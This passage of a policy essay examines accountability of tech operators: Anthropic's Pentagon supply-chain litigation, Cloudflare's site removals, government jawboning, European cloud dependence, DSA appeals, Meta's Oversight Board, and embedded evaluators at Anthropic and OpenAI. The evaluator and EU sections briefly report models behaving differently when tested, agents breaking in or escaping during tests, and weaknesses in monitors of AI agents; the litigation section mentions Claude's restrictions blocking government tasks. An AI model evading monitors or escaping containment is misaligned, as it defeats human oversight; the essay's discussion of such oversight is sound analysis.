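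Meanwhile, other parts of the government were seeking more of Anthropic's technology. Amodei discussed Mythos with White House officials in April, and the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results:

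| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
| Law | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Motive | Punishment for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
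| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law. The two decisions are therefore compatible on the definition of risk, but the courts disagree about why the government acted.

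The government argues that a military can't depend on a tool whose maker may object to a lawful order. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely. But Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority concluded that the president and the defence secretary, rather than a supplier, must balance the risks.

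Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked the episode to the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. The California court noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

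The California court also found weaknesses in the technical evidence. The refusals the government cited in that case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government can still reasonably doubt future versions of Claude, but the same doubt would apply to whatever replaced it.

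Anthropic's strongest argument is that the response was excessive. Both sides agree that the Pentagon could have bought another model, but Hegseth's order would have barred military contractors from dealing with Anthropic even in their civilian work. In her dissent from the Washington ruling, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the 2018 law covers deception and sabotage, not restrictions that a supplier openly states. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

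The majority's reading gives officials great power over contractors, since nearly every software company can change what its next version does. But Henderson's reading also has a drawback, because a supplier could become hard to replace and then announce new limits honestly, and the military would have to rely on ordinary contract law to protect itself.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the military and its contractors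 can't use Claude in the Pentagon's systems. The California ruling was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), though the government was expected to appeal.

### Cloudflare and the sites it dropped

Cloudflare protects websites from attackers who try to knock them offline by flooding them with requests. It doesn't usually host the sites, but a hated site that loses this protection may not stay online for long. Cloudflare has withdrawn it from three such sites without any court order:

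| Year | Site | Reason Cloudflare gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site | The site suggested that Cloudflare secretly agreed with it |
| 2019 | 8chan, a message board where gunmen had posted manifestos | Lawlessness that had caused deaths |
| 2022 | Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassing people | An immediate threat to human life |

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, doubted each decision as he made it. In 2017 he told staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and thrown the Daily Stormer off the internet, and that nobody should have that power. Hackers had been asking Cloudflare to stop protecting the site so they could attack it. Prince thought it wrong to let hackers decide what people could read, and called for future decisions to be transparent and respect due process.

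By 2019 he was arguing instead that "mere conduits" like Cloudflare can't be transparent and consistent because they are invisible to users, according to Brookings' *How hate speech reveals the invisible politics of internet infrastructure*. The argument is weak, because Cloudflare could publish its rules and explain its decisions even if most visitors to a website have never heard of the company.

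In late August 2022 Cloudflare explained why it was still protecting sites it despised. It compared itself to a fire department, which doesn't refuse to save a house because of its owner's character. It also said that after it terminated service to two earlier sites, authoritarian governments had increasingly asked it to drop human rights groups, often quoting its own reasons back to it. Three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms, saying that threats on the forum had escalated faster than the police could respond.

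Critics of Cloudflare's caution point out that keeping a violent site online is also a choice. Two Brookings researchers compare Cloudflare to a traffic controller, who is responsible for leaving a dangerous road open as well as for closing it. People harassed by Kiwi Farms users thought the company had waited far too long to act.

Civil liberties groups, by contrast, worry about infrastructure companies policing content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in 2022 that companies deep in the internet's infrastructure should stay out of it, because they can usually act only against a whole site and every termination invites governments to ask for another. Cloudflare's report of requests from authoritarian governments supports this argument, although Cloudflare did not say how many it received.

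The two groups of critics could agree on a published standard, such as an imminent threat to life, and a written explanation each time an operator applies it. Cloudflare's 2022 reason came close to this standard, while its 2017 reason had more to do with the company's reputation.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

US officials may criticise an operator or ask it to act, but they may not threaten it in order to suppress someone's speech. The Supreme Court applied this rule unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook some unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

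The court asked whether an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Useful evidence includes the official's wording, tone and power over the company, how the company understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Vullo regulated Lloyd's directly, so even a polite hint from her might sound like an order. The court let the NRA's claim proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. In 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages.

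*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard such pressure is to prove. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had no standing to seek an order against the officials. They needed to link particular removals to pressure from particular officials and show that this was likely to happen again. Platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before much of the alleged pressure.

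The court therefore never decided whether the officials had crossed the line. The users' problem is common because the best evidence is usually in private emails between an official and a company, and neither has much reason to publish them. Anthropic had an easier task here because Trump and Hegseth posted their orders online and Anthropic was itself the target.

Informal pressure can achieve what a statute could not because it avoids the steps that let people object. A legislature has to debate a law in public and apply it to everyone, and a court can strike it down. An official can contact the few companies a speaker depends on without a vote, and the speaker may never find out. The companies also have little reason to resist, because an angry regulator could hurt their business far more than losing one customer would.

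Tom Dart, a sheriff near Chicago, showed how well official pressure on private companies can work. He sued the classified advertising site Craigslist over its adult section and lost in 2009. In 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard, urging them to stop handling payments for adverts on a similar site, Backpage. Both did so within days. A federal appeals court said he had proceeded "not by litigation but instead by suffocation" and ordered him to stop.

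App stores are just as easy for governments to pressure. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, on the day Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. Apple said law enforcement had told it about safety risks. The developer sued US officials, saying they had coerced Apple. Bondi publicly claimed credit for the removal, which is much better evidence than the users in *Murthy* had, but a court could still find that Apple acted on its own judgment.

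These limits protect speech, so an official who presses a cloud company to drop a customer for reasons unrelated to speech may not violate the First Amendment, though other laws might apply.

### Europe's dependence on foreign clouds

European governments worry about pressure that reaches them through American companies. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court itself, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative.

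Access to data is a second worry. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are in Europe. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft's French subsidiary told a Senate inquiry in Paris that he couldn't guarantee the company would never hand over French data without France's approval, though he said it had not yet done so.

Leaving these companies would be difficult. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European providers had about 15% of their own cloud market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70%. European authorities have mostly tried to make leaving easier and to move the most sensitive work first:

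| Measure | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| French law on digital security | Adopted May 2024 | Requires protection from foreign governments' access for certain sensitive state data in commercial clouds |
| EU Data Act | Applied from September 2025 | Makes providers help customers switch, and bans switching fees from January 2027 |
| European Commission cloud tender | Launched October 2025 | Offers up to €180 million over six years and judges bidders partly on their independence from foreign control |
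| Schleswig-Holstein's change of software | Email moved by October 2025 | Replaces Microsoft's products in a German state's offices with open-source ones |

The Data Act may do the most to weaken operators' power over their customers, because a customer who can leave cheaply has less to fear from a threat to cut off service. But it can't create a European company able to serve Amazon's largest customers. The Commission's tender is also small compared with the $168 billion that businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

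In response, Microsoft said in April 2025 that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own local management. Both steps would help against a hasty or informal demand, but they offer less protection against a valid US order because the American parent companies still have to obey US law.

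Even a fully European cloud company would probably buy its AI chips from Nvidia. The US rule of November 2026 can already require a data centre in Europe to get an American licence before renting those chips to certain customers, whoever owns the building.

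## Holding operators to account

Operators exercise much of their power through technical systems, while the law that might restrain them deals mainly with rules and markets. Schramm calls this a mismatch between the mode of power and the mode of accountability. A court usually reviews a decision that somebody has communicated, and can ask a person what the rule was and why it applied. But when a satellite network doesn't cover an area, an army there has no order to challenge. The law also treats coverage as a matter of property, contract and managerial discretion, so the company doesn't normally have to justify it in public.

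Long before the internet, some companies governed people without accepting the obligations of a government. The East India Company governed large territories, and some of its directors considered whether it was a sovereign power. But when people demanded justice from it, its executives replied in effect that it was only a business. Schramm sees a similar imbalance today, because companies can fund politicians but don't by default owe individuals the due process that a government does.

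Schramm admits that his contrast between machinery and commands is "slightly exaggerated". People made most of the important decisions in this field, including Musk's over Crimea and Microsoft's over Unit 8200, and a court or regulator could have asked them for their reasons. His argument is stronger for choices that engineers build into a system. A finished system is expensive to change, and investors and local politicians often want to keep it as it is.

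### When customers can leave

The usual checks on a company are competition, consumer choice and corporate governance. Unhappy customers go elsewhere, the company loses money, and its shareholders make the managers improve. Schramm argues that these checks fail when customers have no alternative, or when much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

Some customers have left. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, the International Criminal Court decided to give up Microsoft's office software, and Unit 8200 moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days. Schramm's argument is therefore too strong for customers with money, technical staff and a similar product to move to, but it holds for AFRINIC's members, whose registry has a regional monopoly.

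Unit 8200's move supports the other half of his argument. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance had less effect because the unit could leave. The Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded were not Microsoft's customers, so they could not switch providers. Laws that make switching cheaper, such as the EU's Data Act, do little for people like them.

Shareholders can't always hold operators to account either. Schramm cites figures from early 2026 showing that Musk held 78% of the votes in SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Nvidia's shares are more widely held, but its board reinstated Jensen Huang while its inquiry connected with Megaspeed continued.

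### Five faults

Operators often don't explain their decisions. For example, Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing without publishing its criteria, so a software company that it left out couldn't check whether it qualified. A customer who isn't given a reason can't tell whether the operator made a mistake, applied a rule or gave in to pressure.

Many of operators' decisions cannot be appealed to an independent body, including a registrar's mistaken suspension of a domain name. Cloud customers can sue, but their contract may make suing hardly worthwhile. Amazon's standard agreement limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, which could be far less than the customer lost.

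Conflicts of interest are a separate problem, and investment has made them worse. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing capacity to it. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

A cloud company has a conflict of interest if it must report on an AI developer it has invested in. Suppose Microsoft had to report suspicious training runs to the government, and a report about OpenAI reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion. Microsoft's 27% stake would lose $2.7 billion, and it might also lose OpenAI's cloud fees. An investor could also be too strict with rival developers that rent its cloud. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that partnerships between cloud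 companies and AI developers had given the cloud companies some rights of consultation or control, along with access to sensitive technical and business information. The UK's competition authority found that it couldn't investigate any of the stakes held by Microsoft, Amazon and Google as a merger. Merger law is poorly suited to this problem anyway, because an investor can have a conflict of interest without controlling the developer.

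State pressure often leaves no public record. In 2022 London's police asked Meta to review a clip of a drill song (a form of rap), and Meta removed it. A freedom of information request later showed that the police had asked platforms and streaming services to review or remove drill music 286 times in a year, and the companies had removed it 255 times. The police relied on the companies' own rules rather than court orders. Legal limits on informal pressure do little for a musician who never learns that the police were involved.

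People abroad often have the least power to hold operators and officials to account. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. If an American official pressed Cloudflare to drop a Kenyan newspaper, the newspaper probably couldn't invoke the First Amendment, although Cloudflare could. The newspaper's readers couldn't vote the official out either. Schramm doubts that global votes would solve this, since nobody has settled who should take part and the best-organised groups might win.

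The faults vary from one decision to another:

| Decision | Who decided? | Did they give reasons? | Could anyone appeal? | Who checked from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud:** Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200 | Microsoft | Yes, publicly | Only under the contract | Journalists, and lawyers Microsoft hired |
| **Chip:** Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed | Nvidia | Later, to senators | Only under any contract | US investigators |
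| **Registry:** AFRINIC tried to reclaim Cloud Innovation's addresses | AFRINIC | Yes, in a letter | Yes, in court | Mauritian judges |
| **Platform:** Apple removed ICEBlock | Apple, on the day the attorney general demanded it | Briefly, citing safety | To Apple, or by suing officials | A US court, if the case proceeds |
| **Joint action:** Microsoft took over Lumma's domains | A US judge, at Microsoft's request | Yes, in an order | Yes, after the takeover | The court |

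Both decisions with a clear route of appeal involved judges. But years of litigation helped to paralyse the registry AFRINIC, which is a reason not to rely on courts alone.

### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU has gone furthest towards making companies explain their decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting company that removes material or closes an account because of its content must normally send the customer a statement of reasons. The statement sets out the facts, the law or contract term involved, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. The duty covers cloud companies as well as platforms, but generally not domain registrars, because they don't host the content.

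Platforms also send these statements to a public database. The researchers Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined the 353 million entries that eight large social networks made in its first 100 days. They found that the platforms had only partly kept to the database's intended purpose and structure, and that X's entries conflicted with its own transparency reports. The database is useful for spotting such discrepancies, but users can't tell from a standard code for "violent content" which sentence broke the rule.

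Users can also take a dispute with a platform to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays most of the cost, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision isn't binding, but the platform must take part in good faith.

The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This suggests that the appeals are worth having, though it doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Appeals are also rare, at about ten a day.

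The appeal bodies cover platforms, including app stores, but not ordinary cloud hosting. A European business that loses its cloud account over its content is therefore entitled to reasons but cannot appeal to these bodies. Extending the right of appeal to customers of cloud companies and registrars would fill this gap with fairly little downside, as long as the companies could still act against malware and phishing before any appeal.

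### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a company to create its own appeal body. It began taking cases in 2020 and can overrule Meta on individual posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an article by a founding board member, explains that the board's case decisions bind Meta but its wider recommendations don't. The board now chooses its own 21 members, but Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it.

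The board has often disagreed with Meta. In 2021 it overturned Meta's decision in 14 of the 20 cases it decided. It also overturned the removal of the drill clip and filed the freedom of information request about the police. The board says Meta has adopted, or is working on, about three quarters of its more than 300 recommendations.

Users sent Meta's Oversight Board more than a million appeals in 2021, and nearly all of them went without a ruling. Meta can also make big changes without asking the board. In January 2025 it announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and relax its rules on hateful conduct. In April the board said that Meta had acted hastily and had not published any assessment of the effects on human rights.

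Schramm concludes that the board made Meta somewhat more accountable but couldn't change its business model. The article in Just Security recommends similar bodies for AI companies, with binding powers, members the company doesn't choose and money from an industry-wide fund. These changes would address the board's main weaknesses. Reviewing individual cases would still be too slow for many AI risks, so the article also recommends that these bodies issue guidance before harm occurs.

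### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun letting outside researchers work inside them. This access matters because tests of a finished model can miss earlier dangers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model may cause harm while a company is using it internally, and that much depends on the company's own monitoring. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

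A company can also easily withdraw its safety promises. In February 2026 Anthropic largely dropped its commitment not to train or release models until it had adequate safeguards, according to Just Security. An outsider can't stop such a change but may be able to tell the public what it means in practice.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly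 whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it published a review finding that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR also lists two three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which testers found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents.

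In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the limits of independent review. The researchers could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, which went well beyond the narrow categories it had described in October. It said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern, but readers had to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

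The assessment still gave the public a clearer idea of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

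OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

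OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

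In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw their access. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. METR discloses the social ties, and its critical reviews are good evidence that the ties haven't silenced it. But those reviews don't resolve the problem that Anthropic controls its access. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, though a bank can't remove its examiners.

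A law could give evaluators a right of entry and let a public body choose them. The current agreements cover only AI developers, so they don't let anyone examine how a cloud company closes accounts or how Nvidia vets its buyers.

### The Commission's powers over AI models

Unlike private evaluators, the European Commission has had legal authority since 2 August 2026 to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which generally calls for outside evaluation of the most powerful models.

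The first test may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by AI agents they were testing. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

Some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over such tests, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This may be a good defence for an unreleased model, but it is weaker for one already on sale, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A decision against the companies would settle whether an agent that escapes onto the open internet is still part of a laboratory test.

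The Commission could then order a company to change or withdraw a model, which METR can't do. But it would have to justify the order with evidence that might withstand a court challenge, and it has less day-to-day knowledge of the companies than the people who work inside them. Outside evaluators could help by telling the Commission where to look, if their agreements allowed it.

### Public-utility law and Cohen's objection

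Some scholars would regulate operators like electricity or water companies. Public-utility law traditionally requires a company to serve everyone on fair terms and lets a regulator control its prices. Schramm discusses a broader version by the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman, which would add public alternatives, such as state-run services, and "firewalls" that keep an operator out of certain other businesses. A firewall between renting out computing and owning AI developers would remove the conflict of interest described above, but it would also cut off much of the funding for new models.

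In *Public Utility for What?*, the law professor Julie Cohen objects that utility law deals well with access but badly with design and inputs. A utility regulator can ensure that every home gets electricity at a fair price, but it has traditionally let the company choose between coal and wind, so the United States needed separate laws to limit pollution from power plants. Cohen sees the same gap in AI, where a right to rent chips or use a model at a fair price wouldn't change the model's training data, which she thinks causes many of its falsehoods and antisocial answers.

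She would treat some training data more like hazardous chemicals and keep it out of the supply chain. This includes data about what holds people's attention online, paid promotional content and material from coordinated fake accounts. She also wants compulsory disclosure of where data sets come from and how developers organise them. Her paper is about training data, but the objection also applies to other infrastructure. Fair access alone doesn't give domain name holders an appeal or reveal what a cloud company records.

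A duty to serve could even protect customers who use a service to cause harm. It would have made it harder for Cloudflare to drop Kiwi Farms and for Microsoft to withdraw services from Unit 8200, unless the law let operators refuse harmful uses. The regulator would then have to define those uses, which operators now do themselves.

The American experience of regulating internet providers like utilities is discouraging. Federal regulators adopted utility-style rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Schramm adds that a utility regulator's authority stops at its country's border, while the services operate across borders.

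### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, and victims can sue without waiting for a regulator. Just Security mentions a recent judgment that Meta violated New Mexico's consumer law through poor child safety practices. Infrastructure operators are usually harder to sue because someone else directly caused the harm. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped the Islamic State group carry out an attack in Istanbul. The group had used their services much as anyone could, and the companies had given it no special help with the attack.

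The EU's new product liability law, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue over software. It treats AI systems as products, so someone injured by a defective one doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The law covers injuries, property damage and some loss of data, but a business can't claim compensation under it merely because a cloud company closed its account.

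Governments can also offer AI developers protection from liability in exchange for accepting supervision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose supervision by a private body that the government has authorised. In return, victims couldn't bring certain negligence and similar claims against a developer when a customer misused its model. Several private bodies would compete, and Ball hopes this would lead to better methods than a single regulator would find.

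Developers could choose the most lenient body. Cohen makes a related argument about disclosure, citing the auditors who failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron and the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. She considers it "foolhardy" to rely on private auditors without compulsory, enforced rules. Ball's plan isn't pure self-regulation, since it includes government oversight and safeguards against a race to the bottom. But victims would immediately give up a legal claim in exchange for supervision that might not be strict.

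### Human-rights standards for people abroad

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the only one of these remedies designed for affected people everywhere. Under them, companies should look for human-rights risks, try to prevent them and help people get a remedy. This applies even when a customer causes the harm, if the company's services are directly linked to it. In that case, the company should use whatever influence it has over the customer and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

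By this standard, Microsoft had a responsibility to the Palestinians Unit 8200 had recorded, but withdrawing services from the unit gave them no remedy. Facebook's record in Myanmar is worse. In 2018, after hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled the country, it published an assessment it had commissioned and agreed that it hadn't done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

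The principles aren't binding. The EU turned parts of them into law in 2024 but has since narrowed that law to very large companies and postponed it until 2029. It also dropped an EU-wide rule on compensating victims. The law mainly covers a company's own operations and suppliers, so it may apply to a mine that provides metal for chips but not to a military customer's use of a cloud service. For people outside the operator's home country, the principles mostly provide a standard that journalists, investors and campaigners can cite.

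### Whether heavier duties entrench the largest firms

The main objection to new duties is that they could strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. A giant company can easily afford lawyers, compliance staff and outside evaluators, but a small competitor may not be able to. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after it took effect in 2018. The market became about 17% more concentrated, because websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers. The number of suppliers recovered by the end of the year.

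Lawmakers can reduce this effect by setting duties according to an operator's size. The Digital Services Act exempts small platforms from the appeal system and places its heaviest duties on the largest. For AI, Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of setting a threshold for models, because a threshold would in time cover smaller developers too. Some duties take little work. A registrar that has already examined a phishing page can explain in two sentences why it suspended the name.

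Surveillance is a harder problem because an operator can't give good reasons for a decision or contest an appeal without keeping evidence about the customer, which a government can demand or a hacker can steal. But an operator can explain its decisions without watching everyone. A cloud company could keep a file only on accounts it closes, show it only to the customer and the reviewer, and delete it after the deadline for appeals. Similarly, Cohen notes that a developer can disclose the source and structure of a data set without publishing the personal data in it.

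The objection is strongest against duties to check customers. A government that relies on three cloud companies to monitor AI development has a reason to keep them large and cooperative, and may hesitate to punish them. Requiring operators to give customers reasons for their decisions and a way to appeal doesn't create the same dependence, because it limits what operators may do to customers rather than having them learn more about customers. Lawmakers who want both could introduce reasons and appeals first, so that customers can already contest mistakes when the checks begin.
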